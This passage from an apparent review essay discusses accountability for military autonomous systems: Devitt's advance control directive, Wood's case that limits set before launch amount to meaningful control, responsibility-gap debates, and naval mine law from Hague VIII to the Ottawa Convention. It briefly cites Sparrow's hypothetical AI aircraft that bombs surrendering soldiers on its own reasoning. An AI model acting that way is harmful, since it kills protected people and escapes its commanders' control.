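| 7. Safety procedures | Keep 500 metres from other vessels. If unsure of position, stop, surface and call |
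| 8. Damage and retrieval | Surface and switch on the beacon for a named ship to collect |
| 9. Records | Log positions, sensor data and every choice between options |

Suppose the camera shows a stranded vessel. In a similar case, where the people on board are Australian citizens, Devitt asks whether the machine should help if doing so would give away its position, and whether the commander would have to answer for its inaction. She doesn't settle either question, but she argues that commanders are responsible for what a machine fails to do as well as for what it does, so the planning must cover both.

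If the directive had no entry for this case, the vehicle would simply carry on mapping. An entry might read as follows:

> If you detect a distress signal, or a vessel has drifted without power for an hour, stop the survey. Stay 500 metres away, send the position and a picture to the duty officer, and wait. If no reply comes within 30 minutes, broadcast the position on the distress frequency. Stay until help arrives or the battery falls to a quarter.

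The commander can decide in advance that life matters more than secrecy. Defining "stranded" is harder. A fishing boat drifting with its engine off would meet the test above, and every false alarm would reveal the vehicle's position. A stricter test would miss some people who needed help. Simulation could estimate how often each mistake would happen, but the commander would still have to decide how many false alarms are worth one rescue. The passengers' nationality should probably play no part, since the vehicle cannot detect it and it does not change the danger they are in.

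The entry also lets the duty officer take over once the vehicle transmits. Similarly, the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that Devitt describes, crosses the ocean by itself, but people operate it remotely when it has to avoid a collision. When a machine can stop and ask, telling it to do so is probably the best instruction for most surprises. The directive matters most when the machine can't ask, or when asking would itself do harm.

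### Conditions on the commander

A signed directive makes the commander responsible only if the commander meets three conditions, which Devitt calls autonomy, knowledge and capability.

Autonomy means that the decision must be the commander's own. Devitt begins with Kant, for whom a free decision must be independent of desire and fear of punishment, but concedes that no one may be able to meet this standard. John Stuart Mill's account is easier to apply, since it allows a commander to be persuaded by advice as long as the commander's own reasoning determines the decision. Coercion, manipulation and habitual deference to a machine all defeat autonomy. A commander who received only the facts that suited someone else's agenda would not be fully responsible either.

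Knowledge means understanding the likely results of the order. Devitt wants commanders to have "advance situational awareness", the ability to imagine future situations in enough detail to be responsible for them when they occur, even while out of contact. She compares this to informed consent. But as the English cases showed, a patient may validly refuse treatment while knowing rather little about it. A commander surely needs to know more, since other people will bear most of the risk.

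Capability covers the skills for the job, such as reasoning about hypothetical situations and probabilities, knowing how the machine reasons, and knowing what makes it halt. Devitt thinks the work may suit a different kind of officer. Courage matters less than the patience to spend many hours in simulation and attend to detail. Each state would decide how much training to require and could test commanders against a benchmark.

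The third condition raises a difficulty. When Devitt first sets out what moral responsibility requires, she includes the capacity to act "during events involving ethical risk", which the commander of a machine that nobody can contact doesn't have. Her later discussion of capability is about skill in planning and command, so she seems to assume that the power to act beforehand can replace it. This is plausible as an account of blame, since someone who leaves a trap in the woods is responsible for whatever it catches while they are asleep. But being responsible for the trap doesn't mean they were entitled to set it, and a directive has to establish both responsibility and entitlement.

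Devitt's legal argument relies on Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie (2022), who argue that a distant device can remain under command if it has an adequate connection with an identifiable person who directs it and is accountable for it. She also reports that they found no conclusive answer in existing treaties on how command applies to autonomous systems. A directive could be evidence of that connection, because it would show who gave the order, what they meant the machine to do and what they ruled out.

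### Orders to people and orders to machines

Commanders already give written orders in advance to people who will be out of contact. Many modern armies do this through "mission command", in which the commander explains the purpose of a mission and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. In a 2019 article for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, Mark McCallum traces the idea to Prussian reforms after Napoleon defeated Prussia. According to the Australian doctrine he quotes, mission command requires mutual trust, which comes only from "intensive, realistic training".

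A subordinate under mission command can abandon a plan that no longer serves its purpose. Suppose soldiers have orders to hold a bridge so that a relief column can cross. If they learn the column has taken another road, they can leave. A machine would leave only if its planners had thought to include the column's route among its conditions, or had somehow given it a usable representation of the purpose of holding the bridge.

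Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster, and concludes that both commanders and autonomous systems need to be agile. Yet she also expects orders for machines to be more analytical than orders for people, with many more options and authorised paths. Such orders look more like the plan at Goose Green than like mission command. A machine can store far more paths than a soldier can remember, which should help, but it may still meet a situation that fits none of them.

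McCallum argues on The Forge that soldiers trust each other partly because recruitment, training and regular testing make their behaviour predictable, and suggests governing autonomous systems as the military governs aviation. A machine that keeps learning in service might need to requalify regularly, as aircrew do. The article predates the chapter, but it points to a gap in the proposal. If a machine keeps learning after the commander signs, the description of its capabilities may be out of date before the directive expires.

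### Australia's system of control

To test how a directive might fit into a real military, Devitt looks at the "system of control" that Australia described in a 2019 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In this system, people control a weapon at many points over its life, not only when it fires. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, gives the example of a rifle. A government decides to acquire the rifle, specialists test it and review its legality, soldiers train with it, and orders limit when they may fire it.

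Sanders counts nine stages in the Australian system. Devitt groups the material under five headings:

1. Legal foundations and design.
2. Testing, legal review and training.
3. Strategic guidance before deployment.
4. The government's decision to deploy.
5. The decision to employ the weapon, which includes targeting permissions and rules of engagement.

Review after use informs all of them. Sanders explains that under this approach a weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without human intervention after the decision to deploy it, if the earlier controls were good enough. For instance, whether a strike is proportionate can depend on its exact time and place, so the people who program or deploy the weapon might bar it from strikes where it couldn't assess such facts.

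Disarmament campaigners were not satisfied. Acheson (2019), in *It's time to exercise human control over the CCW*, objected that Australia seemed to treat design, testing, certification and rules of engagement as sufficient control. The criticism is fair to the extent that a list of stages doesn't specify how good each control has to be. Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer who finds the approach useful, also says Australia still has to specify the standards and decide which legal judgments it can delegate to a machine. The system also largely describes what modern militaries already do, so they could easily adopt it without changing anything.

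Australia has kept the general approach. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, the Department of Defence told a subcommittee that a "system of controls" applies to all its technologies, including autonomous weapons. The department's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) also calls for responsible use "at all stages of the technology lifecycle". An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that Australia was not among the 42 states that advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

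The advance control directive is not part of this system, and Devitt states that Australia has not committed to it. It would draw on the results of the earlier stages and add a document, missing from those stages, in which a particular commander accepts responsibility for a particular deployment.

### Can a commander foresee enough?

Devitt opens her discussion of command with a warning from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, that no model of war can support a commander at all times. She leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns, and accepts that a directive may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. This concession is in tension with her earlier assurance that a machine can't deviate from an authorised set of actions. Even if a machine can't choose to disobey, it can still do something that nobody meant to authorise.

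The ICRC (2019) was more pessimistic in a working paper for the same talks, writing that all autonomous weapons will "always display a degree of unpredictability" because they interact with their surroundings. Limits on the task, time and area might reduce this to some extent, but control software based on machine learning adds more unpredictability.

Devitt suggests beginning with cases where planners can be more certain and unintended harm is less likely. Her examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes that disable a ship, and automatic defences against cyberattack. The search robot is a good example because its failure would usually leave the miners no worse off. The torpedo is a strange choice for a list of less controversial cases, because a mistake about which ship to hit could kill everyone on board. A commander need not foresee everything, but does need good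 reason to think that any unforeseen outcome will be tolerable. This is much easier to show for a slow, unarmed survey vehicle than for a weapon.

### Can a machine be party to a contract?

Devitt assumes that trust between humans and AI in military operations can be contractual, and that the contract must be explicit. She borrows from Jacovi and colleagues (2021) the idea that trusting an agent means believing it will uphold certain contracts, and she describes obligations on both the AI and its developer.

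Taken literally, the comparison to a contract is hard to accept. A machine can't agree to terms, gains nothing from keeping them and can't pay damages for breaking them. Even the medical model is not a contract, since a valid refusal binds doctors whether or not they agree to it. Devitt, who notes that she is not a lawyer, presents the comparison as a way to encourage creative thinking and leaves the choice of a legal instrument for later.

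The proposal still works if the obligations are between people. A developer can promise that the machine will stay within stated limits, and a commander can order its use on that basis. After an incident, investigators can compare what happened with what each of them wrote. The word "order" would describe the commander's part just as well, without suggesting that everyone affected has agreed to the terms.

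### One signature and many contributors

A signature doesn't prove that the person who signed understood the document. Devitt recognises this in her discussion of medicine, where she argues that the validity of consent depends on how the person reached the decision. Her safeguards are training, many hours of simulation, and assessment of the commander's skills beforehand and in reviews after operations. She also suggests that the commander who signs should know the system intimately, while more senior officers need a summary of its main decision points and limits. For Sanders, the real test is whether an operator understands a system's limitations when deploying it in a novel situation. A record of rehearsals would be better evidence of this than a signature, especially if the commander had to predict what the machine would do in scenarios not covered in training.

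Even a well-informed signatory depends on programmers, testers, lawyers and manufacturers. Devitt considers whether the whole team should share responsibility, and compares the case with self-driving cars. Under legislation Australia was considering, the company behind the software would be liable for accidents caused by the automated driver. She rejects this model for war. Military force serves a political purpose, and she thinks other countries can judge whether its use was appropriate only if specific people are answerable for it. She tentatively suggests that if several directives are in force at once, the higher commander should understand each one and accept ultimate responsibility.

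Concentrating responsibility in this way may prevent what Sanders fears in a system with many stages, that everyone will assume legal compliance is "someone else's problem", but it could also be unfair. Devitt calls a soldier who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "cooked apple", as distinct from a bad apple, who knowingly breaks the rules. A commander could easily become a cooked apple by signing a directive that specialists wrote about software that nobody has fully explained. Devitt's proposed directive separates the functions that the manufacturer designed from the behaviour that the commander authorised. That helps when either the manufacturer or the commander has plainly made a mistake, but it helps less when the harm comes from an interaction between software and orders that each seemed sound.

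There may be no one to hold criminally responsible in such a case. Rain Liivoja, one of the legal scholars on whom Devitt relies, told the Australian parliamentary subcommittee that perhaps no individual would have the intent needed for criminal responsibility, but that the state would still be responsible for having chosen to use the system. The subcommittee agreed. The Australian Human Rights Commission was less confident, warning of a "responsibility vacuum" if no individual has to account for what the weapon does. State responsibility might bring the victims some redress, but it does not give them the particular accountable person whom Devitt thinks legitimacy in war requires.

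Devitt claims that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, there ought to be a directive that sets out the justification and opens it to scrutiny. A critic who thinks that no such weapon is ever justified could accept this without changing their mind. She does not claim that a directive would make any given weapon acceptable, and she endorses no particular use of autonomous systems. Her chapter offers a method but does not specify the legal requirements, prohibitions or operational limits that each case would need.

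### Later work

Few writers seem to have built on the proposal or criticised it in detail. Abbink and colleagues mention it in one sentence of their introduction, as a discussion of the accountability of military personnel. Mishra, Singh and colleagues discuss the advance control directive by name in *Meaningful Human Control and Morality*. Their abstract presents the same problem of machines too fast or too slow for human attention, the same medical precedent and the same idea of "autonomy command", but does not announce a trial or a worked example of a directive. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, raise the wider question, still open, of how legal responsibility can be maintained when military decisions become more complex and "distributed".

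The central practical claim is that commanders understand a machine better after rehearsing with it at human speed. This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give some officers a written briefing and others the slowed-down or sped-up simulation, then ask both groups to predict what the machine would do in situations neither had seen. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

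## Wood's argument: control through limits set before launch

Devitt's directive would record the limits on a machine that nobody can contact. The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks that setting such limits can amount to controlling the machine. In his article *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood 2026, first published online in November 2025), he defends this view for weapons that no one can guide or override after launch. He claims that if such weapons are wrong, the reason need not be a lack of meaningful human control. He doesn't argue that armies should use them, and his claim leaves room for other objections, such as that machines should never kill people.

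### The argument

Wood does not number his premises, but there are roughly four.

1. A person can control a tool without exercising that control while the tool works.
2. Before launch, a person can narrow what a weapon is able to do by choosing its equipment, the place, the time and the targets.
3. Someone who understands the weapon well enough to foresee what it is likely to do, and who sets the limits accordingly, uses it to extend their own will.
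4. A weapon that extends its user's will is under that user's meaningful control.

If all four are true, a weapon beyond recall can be under meaningful human control.

To support the first premise, Wood imagines an office thermostat that senses how warm he feels and learns to keep him at what feels like 72 degrees Fahrenheit (22 degrees Celsius). He can change the setting only early in the morning, and the device heats and cools the room without him for the rest of the day, yet it seems natural to say that he controls it. Wood says much the same of anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery. Gunners can't call back an ordinary shell, but few people conclude that they have no control over their guns.

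The second premise covers limits of very different strength. Some are physical: a weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away. Others depend on the software working, such as a timer that switches the weapon off after an hour, a list of markings it must not strike, or a level of confidence it must reach before it fires. Wood treats all of these as ways to narrow the possible outcomes, and mentions only in passing that the timer could malfunction. The difference probably deserves more attention, since an empty fuel tank stops a weapon even if its software has failed.

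The third and fourth premises are more controversial, and Wood's main example shows what they involve.

### Tanks, bulldozers and the hour of attack

Wood's example is an imagined anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. Wood names the Brimstone missile and the BAT submunition as real weapons that work similarly. The imagined weapon can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor, which are also heavy and loud.

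A deployer who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are likely to be at home but tanks are still in the field. Where military and civilian vehicles mix, they might add a camera and require all sensors to agree before the weapon fires. On soft ground, where even a tank causes little vibration, they might switch off the vibration sensor.

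A hypothetical example shows how much the time of an attack can matter. Suppose ten tanks and four tractors are in the area at noon, and the weapon will attack any of the fourteen. At midnight the tanks are still there, but each tractor has only a one in a hundred chance of being out. The average number of tractors at risk falls from four per attack to 0.04, or one in every 25 attacks. The sensors are no better at midnight than at noon, so the improvement comes entirely from the deployer's knowledge of when local farmers work.

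That knowledge can be wrong or out of date. Farmers may work through the night at harvest time, and a family escaping the fighting may well leave after dark on a tractor. Roff and Moyes require that the information behind a decision still be relevant. This requirement therefore applies to the limits as much as to the choice of target.

In a companion article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that the risk to construction vehicles may make a particular use of such a weapon unlawful, but not the weapon itself. Even a use with a known risk to civilians may be lawful if destroying the tanks is important enough, no more discriminating weapon is available and the expected harm is not excessive. Wood adds that a weapon's limitations never excuse its user, who should consider them when deciding where and when not to use it.

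The law protects wounded soldiers who can no longer fight, and limits can also help to keep them safe. Wood suggests restricting a weapon that can't recognise them to a single strike, so that it can't go on to kill people it has just wounded.

### The policy loop and the firing loop

Wood borrows a distinction from Welsh's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* (2016) between two loops in which people might control a weapon. In the policy loop, someone defines the rules about whom to fight, where and how, and in the firing loop, a person or machine applies those rules to select and engage a target. The phrases "in", "on" and "out of the loop" usually describe only the firing loop. A mine has nobody in its firing loop, but people decided beforehand where to lay it and what would set it off. Welsh wanted a ban on machines that devise their own targeting rules without human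 review.

Wood thinks meaningful control depends on the policy loop. Welsh did not go that far. He wanted people in both loops wherever the pace of battle allowed, and treated anti-tank and naval mines as exceptions. Human control of a policy also doesn't make it a decent one. Welsh's article opens with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a swarm of armed drones sets out to kill all the men of a certain age in a city. Whoever wrote that rule would be a war criminal despite being in the policy loop.

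A person can also write a rule without knowing what it will pick out. "Attack heavy vehicles with powerful engines" is a human policy even if its author doesn't know about the building site next to the road, whose vehicles also fit that description.

### When a human approves every strike

Wood contrasts weapons that extend a user's will with "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over judgments they ought to make themselves. His main example is the AI decision aid, software that sifts more intelligence than analysts could read and recommends targets but cannot fire a weapon. Wood thinks this arrangement can be more dangerous than a weapon that cannot be recalled, though many people would consider it safer because a human approves every strike.

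The analyst sees the software's recommendation before forming an opinion, and it influences everything the analyst then considers. Disagreement is also hard to justify because the software has processed far more data than the analyst has. As analysts come to trust the software more than themselves, they defer to it more, until they are approving strikes without judging them. By contrast, the deployer of an autonomous weapon has to work out without a recommendation which targets to attack, who else might be nearby and which limits would protect them, knowing that they cannot change anything later.

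This is a plausible account of how approval becomes empty, and it fits Asaro's description of an operator who presses a button for each target on a list. But the comparison is uneven because Wood sets a conscientious deployer beside a deferential analyst, and deployers can be lazy too. If an officer accepts the area, hour and sensor settings that planning software suggests, the officer has left the decision to the software and won't get another chance to make it after launch. An analyst who has to write down an opinion before seeing the recommendation may offload very little.

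Wood accepts that design and training affect which way a decision aid works, and calls his treatment of the distinction a first look. The distinction is probably more useful for describing how people reach decisions than for classifying machines. Some orders given in advance and some approvals given on the spot would then count as offloading.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a stricter account of control. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to what people do through machines, and propose two necessary conditions for control. The tracking condition requires that the system be able to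 respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that one can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who has a proper moral understanding of what the system does.

Tracking requires a machine's behaviour to vary with its controller's reasons, as Santoni de Sio, Mecacci, Calvert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. A causal link between person and machine is not enough. Suppose a commander launches a weapon against tanks because they threaten a town. An hour later, the crews have abandoned the tanks and refugees are sheltering beside them. The commander's reasons now count against the strike, but the weapon attacks anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think autonomous weapons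 are likely to fail this condition because they can't follow the reasoning the law requires or adjust to everything in their surroundings that matters morally.

Wood replies that this asks too much, since his thermostat doesn't track moral reasons either. Suppose he is wearing a thick sweater on the day a colleague with a medical condition visits. The thermostat cools the room, and the colleague may fall ill. Wood says he controlled the thermostat all along but forgot what he owed his colleague. He adds that international law doesn't require a weapon to respond to reasons. Machines only execute processes, so the duty to reason falls on the people who use them.

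Wood is right about where the duty falls, but his example works only because he could have known in the morning that the colleague was coming. If the colleague instead decided at noon to drop in, when it was too late to change the setting, the colleague would still fall ill, even though nobody had forgotten anything. Wood may control the thermostat in some sense, but not one that helps the colleague. The tracking condition is meant for cases like this, which must be common in war.

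In another reply, Wood considers someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. He thinks this person has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally. Anyone who denies this, he argues, must also say that a marksman loses control whenever the wind blows. But a marksman can estimate the wind and allow for it, whereas the blind shooter has no idea where the bullet will land, so one can consistently say that only the marksman has meaningful control.

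The two accounts may be closer than this exchange suggests. Launching only at night makes the weapon's strikes depend, crudely, on whether farmers are present, and sparing farmers is one of the commander's moral reasons. Limits set before launch can therefore provide some tracking as long as the facts behind them hold. Wood's account should satisfy tracing more easily, because it already depends on an informed person launching the weapon.

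### Control over individual attacks

Campaigners have asked for more specific control, and with good reason. Article 36 demanded control over individual attacks in 2013, and Human Rights Watch took the same position in 2016, writing that controlling "overall operations" was not enough. Whether a strike is proportionate depends partly on who is near the target at the time, and a decision about a whole operation can't take account of that. For a similar reason, Asaro requires a human decision in each use of force.

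Wood calls this standard a ban in disguise. It would rule out missile-defence systems, which he thinks are unobjectionable and which often have to act without waiting for a human. It might also rule out weapons with no autonomy, such as a warhead that scatters smaller bombs over an area, if each bomb's impact counts as an attack. He also points out that in law an "attack" can be a larger concerted effort, not only a single strike.

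The charge of disguise is weak against Human Rights Watch, which said openly that only a ban could guarantee the control it wanted. Missile defence is a harder case for campaigners, but they could exempt systems that hit only incoming munitions. The scattered bombs are a poor comparison because they all land within moments on ground that someone has just chosen. An autonomous weapon might hit its last tank an hour after its first, with different people nearby each time.

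Wood's legal point needs more work. Wood says that responsible use will demand narrow limits of place and time, but doesn't say how narrow, or what makes a series of strikes one attack. If destroying every tank in one map square within an hour is a single attack, destroying every tank in a province within a month might be one too. A workable rule might be that strikes belong to the same attack only while the assessment of civilian risk that justified the first still holds for the last. Even then, if no one can contact the weapon, it would be hard to meet the duty to call off an attack when the facts change.

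### Release and effects

These replies rest on Wood's view that one can control a weapon without controlling its effects. He imagines a combatant who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square. The combatant knows that the weapon may mistake a bulldozer for a tank and launches it at night to reduce the risk, but it hits a bulldozer anyway. Wood says that the weapon was still under meaningful control. He compares the combatant to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. In his view, people never fully control outcomes, but they can control the actions and processes they set in motion.

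Control surely can't require certainty, but the bulldozer shows that "extending the will" can mean two things. A weapon that hits a tank does what the combatant wanted, while one that hits the bulldozer does something the combatant did not want but knew might happen. If foreseen accidents count as extensions of the will, people who live in D-14 should not be reassured by meaningful control, because it is compatible with a great deal of unwanted killing.

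The grenade is also easier to predict. Its fragments scatter at random, but over a roughly known distance and almost at once. With the autonomous weapon, the combatant also has to predict where people will be an hour later. Wood accepts that users will probably need to take more precautions as distance and delay grow, and that a weapon may be so unpredictable that its user can't limit its effects as the law requires. He treats that inability as a failure of distinction rather than of control, so his dispute with the campaigners is partly about words. But people asked for meaningful control because they were worried about what weapons do after release, so a definition that allows control to be complete at release leaves out much of what they wanted.

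A similar problem affects an example in Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, where autonomous drones clear an enemy trench with nobody watching. They are confined to the trench and to a short period. Wood reasons that gunners who shell a trench make no further judgments while they fire, so sending in the drones is arguably no worse. Yet in his article on distinction, Wood argues that what the law requires of soldiers depends on what they are in a position to see. A pilot overhead can't be expected to notice that someone in the trench is too badly wounded to fight, but an infantryman in the trench can. A drone in the trench is much closer to the infantryman's position than to the gunner's. If its sensors can detect raised hands, as Wood thinks machines can, the standard for artillery is too low for it.

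### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Killing enemies when nobody can answer for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow, like Human Rights Watch later, finds it unsatisfactory to blame the designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself. The more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it seems to blame the people behind it. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

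Wood answers that machines have no will and decide nothing, so whatever follows is still the doing of the humans who use them. In a reply to the philosopher Isaac Taylor, Wood (2024) had already written that in almost all cases some human will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for what follows from it. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that our moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame. The training card *Principles into Practice* uses a comparison from Deane Baker's book on killer robots, in which the user of an autonomous weapon is like a dog owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without directly controlling it.

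Wood and Sparrow are largely discussing different machines. Sparrow writes that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His argument concerns machines that learn from experience and form their own beliefs and values. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field, so the two might well agree about an anti-tank weapon with fixed software.

Wood's answer is still incomplete, because showing that the machine is not responsible doesn't show that a human is. An officer might test the sensors, ask about the harvest and choose the hour well, and the weapon could still kill a family on a tractor. The officer authorised the launch, but it may be unfair to blame them for the deaths. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible when they lacked the relevant kind of control may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court.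 Sparrow accepts that accidents like this happen in any war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. Wood therefore needs to show that blameless errors would be rare, which is an empirical question about how well people understand the weapons they launch.

Sparrow also writes that part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, which are not intelligent machines, is that no one takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. One could say the same of any weapon that attacks whatever fits a profile. Wood's limits help here because a person who chooses the area, the hour and the type of vehicle has decided a good deal about who might die, though that person decides less when the limits are wider.

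In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) would prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop but might permit some with a human on the loop, under restrictive conditions. He suggests that collective responsibility could help address the responsibility gap. Devitt would resist this because she wants particular people to answer for the use of force.

### Before, during and after deployment

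Ilse Verdiesen, a Dutch researcher, divides human control over autonomous weapons into what people do before, during and after deployment. Beforehand they can design and test the weapon, train its users and set its limits. During deployment they may be able to watch it and intervene. Afterwards they can investigate what happened. When no one can contact the weapon, people can do little during deployment, and Wood relies almost entirely on what they do beforehand.

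The last phase could do more than Wood proposes. Verdiesen distinguishes accountability, the duty to explain one's conduct to those entitled to ask, from blame. The officer whose weapon killed the family may not deserve blame, but should still have to explain why that hour seemed safe. The explanation may warn the next planner that people in the area travel at night. It also requires evidence, and a missile that explodes on its target destroys any record it hasn't already transmitted.

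### Weapons and users outside the argument

Wood's conclusion assumes that humans have ultimate control over a weapon's program, which he says rules out systems that can learn in the field. A weapon whose software changes only between missions would presumably qualify, but its users would need to know what each update had changed.

Wood also says that launching a weapon does not by itself amount to meaningful control, because the user must know how to use it properly. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which generally home in on the strongest radio source they find and can't tell military sources from civilian ones. If someone fires one where there are civilian transmitters, it may well hit the wrong target, but it will have worked as designed and the fault is the user's. Wood concludes that reliability depends on the user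 and the setting as well as the weapon. An order given in advance should therefore probably specify who may launch the weapon, since another officer given the same weapon and limits might not understand them.

This condition is hard to reconcile with what Wood says about the person who fires blindly into the air. If meaningful control requires competence, that person doesn't have meaningful control. If they do have it and are merely misusing it, then careless users can have meaningful control. Requiring competence seems the better choice, because otherwise meaningful control would hardly be worth demanding. But then judging whether a weapon is under control requires knowing how carefully the user prepared, as well as examining the weapon and its limits.

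Finally, Wood assumes that states and soldiers are acting in good faith and trying to obey the law. If they weren't, he argues, no rules would matter and there would be no point in discussing control. This overlooks the many commanders who respect the law but are under pressure, and might want the next launch to cover a slightly larger area for slightly longer. Limits are easy to stretch because few people outside the unit will know what they were, and each extension looks small next to the last. A rule about who may widen them, with a record of every change, might well restrain these commanders, even though it would not stop a war criminal.

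## Naval mines and uncrewed warships

A naval mine is much simpler than the weapons Devitt and Wood discuss, but it too acts on a decision someone made earlier. A person chooses a stretch of water, arms the mine and leaves. Days or years later, a ship touches it and it explodes. The person who laid it doesn't choose the ship, and a basic contact mine can't tell a battleship from a ferry. For more than a century, the law of naval war has therefore had to deal with people who set a weapon and leave.

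### The rules of 1907

States agreed on limits on naval mines in Hague Convention VIII of 1907, soon after the Russo-Japanese War. *From technology to law*, an article on the legal status of sea drones, describes it as the only international convention on mine and torpedo warfare. In the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the preamble acknowledges that it was impossible to forbid contact mines and states the aim of making the sea as safe as possible for peaceful shipping.

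Under Article I, a drifting contact mine must become harmless at most an hour after whoever laid it ceases to control it. An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed. The user relied on the mooring to keep the mine in a chosen place, or on the aim to send the torpedo at a chosen ship, so the weapon must stop being dangerous once that has failed. Nothing holds a drifting mine in place, so the article instead limits how long it can stay dangerous after control ends.

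Article III sets no fixed deadline for making anchored mines that stay in place harmless. States must do their utmost to do so "within a limited time" and take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping. If they stop watching the mines, they must warn shipowners and governments of the danger zones, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". A navy could presumably delay the warning for as long as it found surprise useful.

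Other articles are weaker still. Article II forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a state could get around the ban by saying it also hoped to sink a warship. Article VI requires states without suitable mines to convert their old ones only "as soon as possible". Under Article VII, the convention applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party to it.

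After the fighting ends, Article V requires each state to do its utmost to remove the mines it laid. If it anchored them off an enemy's coast, it must tell the enemy where they are, and each side must then clear its own waters as quickly as it can. But the convention doesn't require anyone to compensate the owners of a ship that strikes a mine, or to record which officer ordered the minefield.

According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a history of the treaty and its use, the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. It also does not strictly cover modern influence mines, which react to signals such as a ship's magnetism or sound instead of contact. The history still concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, which binds states because they follow it as a matter of obligation. *From technology to law* goes further and says the convention's core principles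 have become customary law.

Some newer mines can do more than the convention required. The Turkish Malaman can reportedly identify and categorise ships and choose when to explode. Operators can switch it on and off remotely, and it can neutralise itself. The person who laid it can therefore withdraw a permission that no longer makes sense, which makes leaving the mine live harder to excuse.

### Why the length of the permission matters

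An invented example shows how quickly the risk grows with time. Suppose ships that nobody may lawfully attack enter a mined stretch of water at an average rate of 0.02 an hour, or one every 50 hours, and that they arrive independently of one another. The chance that at least one will enter while the mines are live is

1 − e^(−rate × time)

The chance that a protected ship enters is about 2 per cent over one hour, 38 per cent over 24 hours and 97 per cent over a week. A commander could reasonably expect no protected ship to enter within the hour but could not reasonably expect this for the week, even though the place, the mines and the traffic are the same.

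The chance of an explosion would be lower, because a ship can enter the area without hitting a mine. In the formula, the risk depends only on the product of rate and time. If a warning to shipowners halves the traffic, the risk over 24 hours falls to 21 per cent, the same as if the mines expired after 12 hours. Warnings and expiry can therefore partly replace each other, which may be why the convention could leave the deadline for anchored mines so vague. But if military needs delay a warning, it does not protect the ships that arrive before it is issued.

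Assuming steady traffic probably understates the risk of long permissions. Merchant ships tend to avoid a war zone and return when the fighting ends, so more of them enter the minefield after its military purpose has gone.

Expiry also has to work in every mine. If a navy lays 100 mines and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing to disarm, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will stay live after the deadline. As with Wood's timer, the time limit depends on the device that enforces it, so the commander should plan for mines that fail to expire.

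### A weapon that most states banned

Most states decided that no set of limits on anti-personnel landmines was good enough. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 commits its members "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The ban allows no exceptions, so a mine with a reliable timer is as unlawful as one that stays live for decades. It doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, as the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) notes, so the ban doesn't affect Wood's comparison with anti-tank mines.

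A navy can warn shipowners and governments about a mined patch of sea, and ships can usually sail around it. On land, the mines may lie in a field that a family has to farm or on the path to a well, so the rate at which protected people enter is much higher, and a notice sent through diplomatic channels is unlikely to reduce it by much. A timer would still help, but it would have to be very short, and a mine that lasts an hour is of little use to an army that wants to hold a border for months.

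Five members have since left the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania submitted their withdrawals on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, each to take effect six months later (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Poland's was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, and 162 members remain. All five gave security as their reason, citing dramatically altered conditions after Russia, which never joined the convention, invaded Ukraine in 2022 (UN News, 2025).

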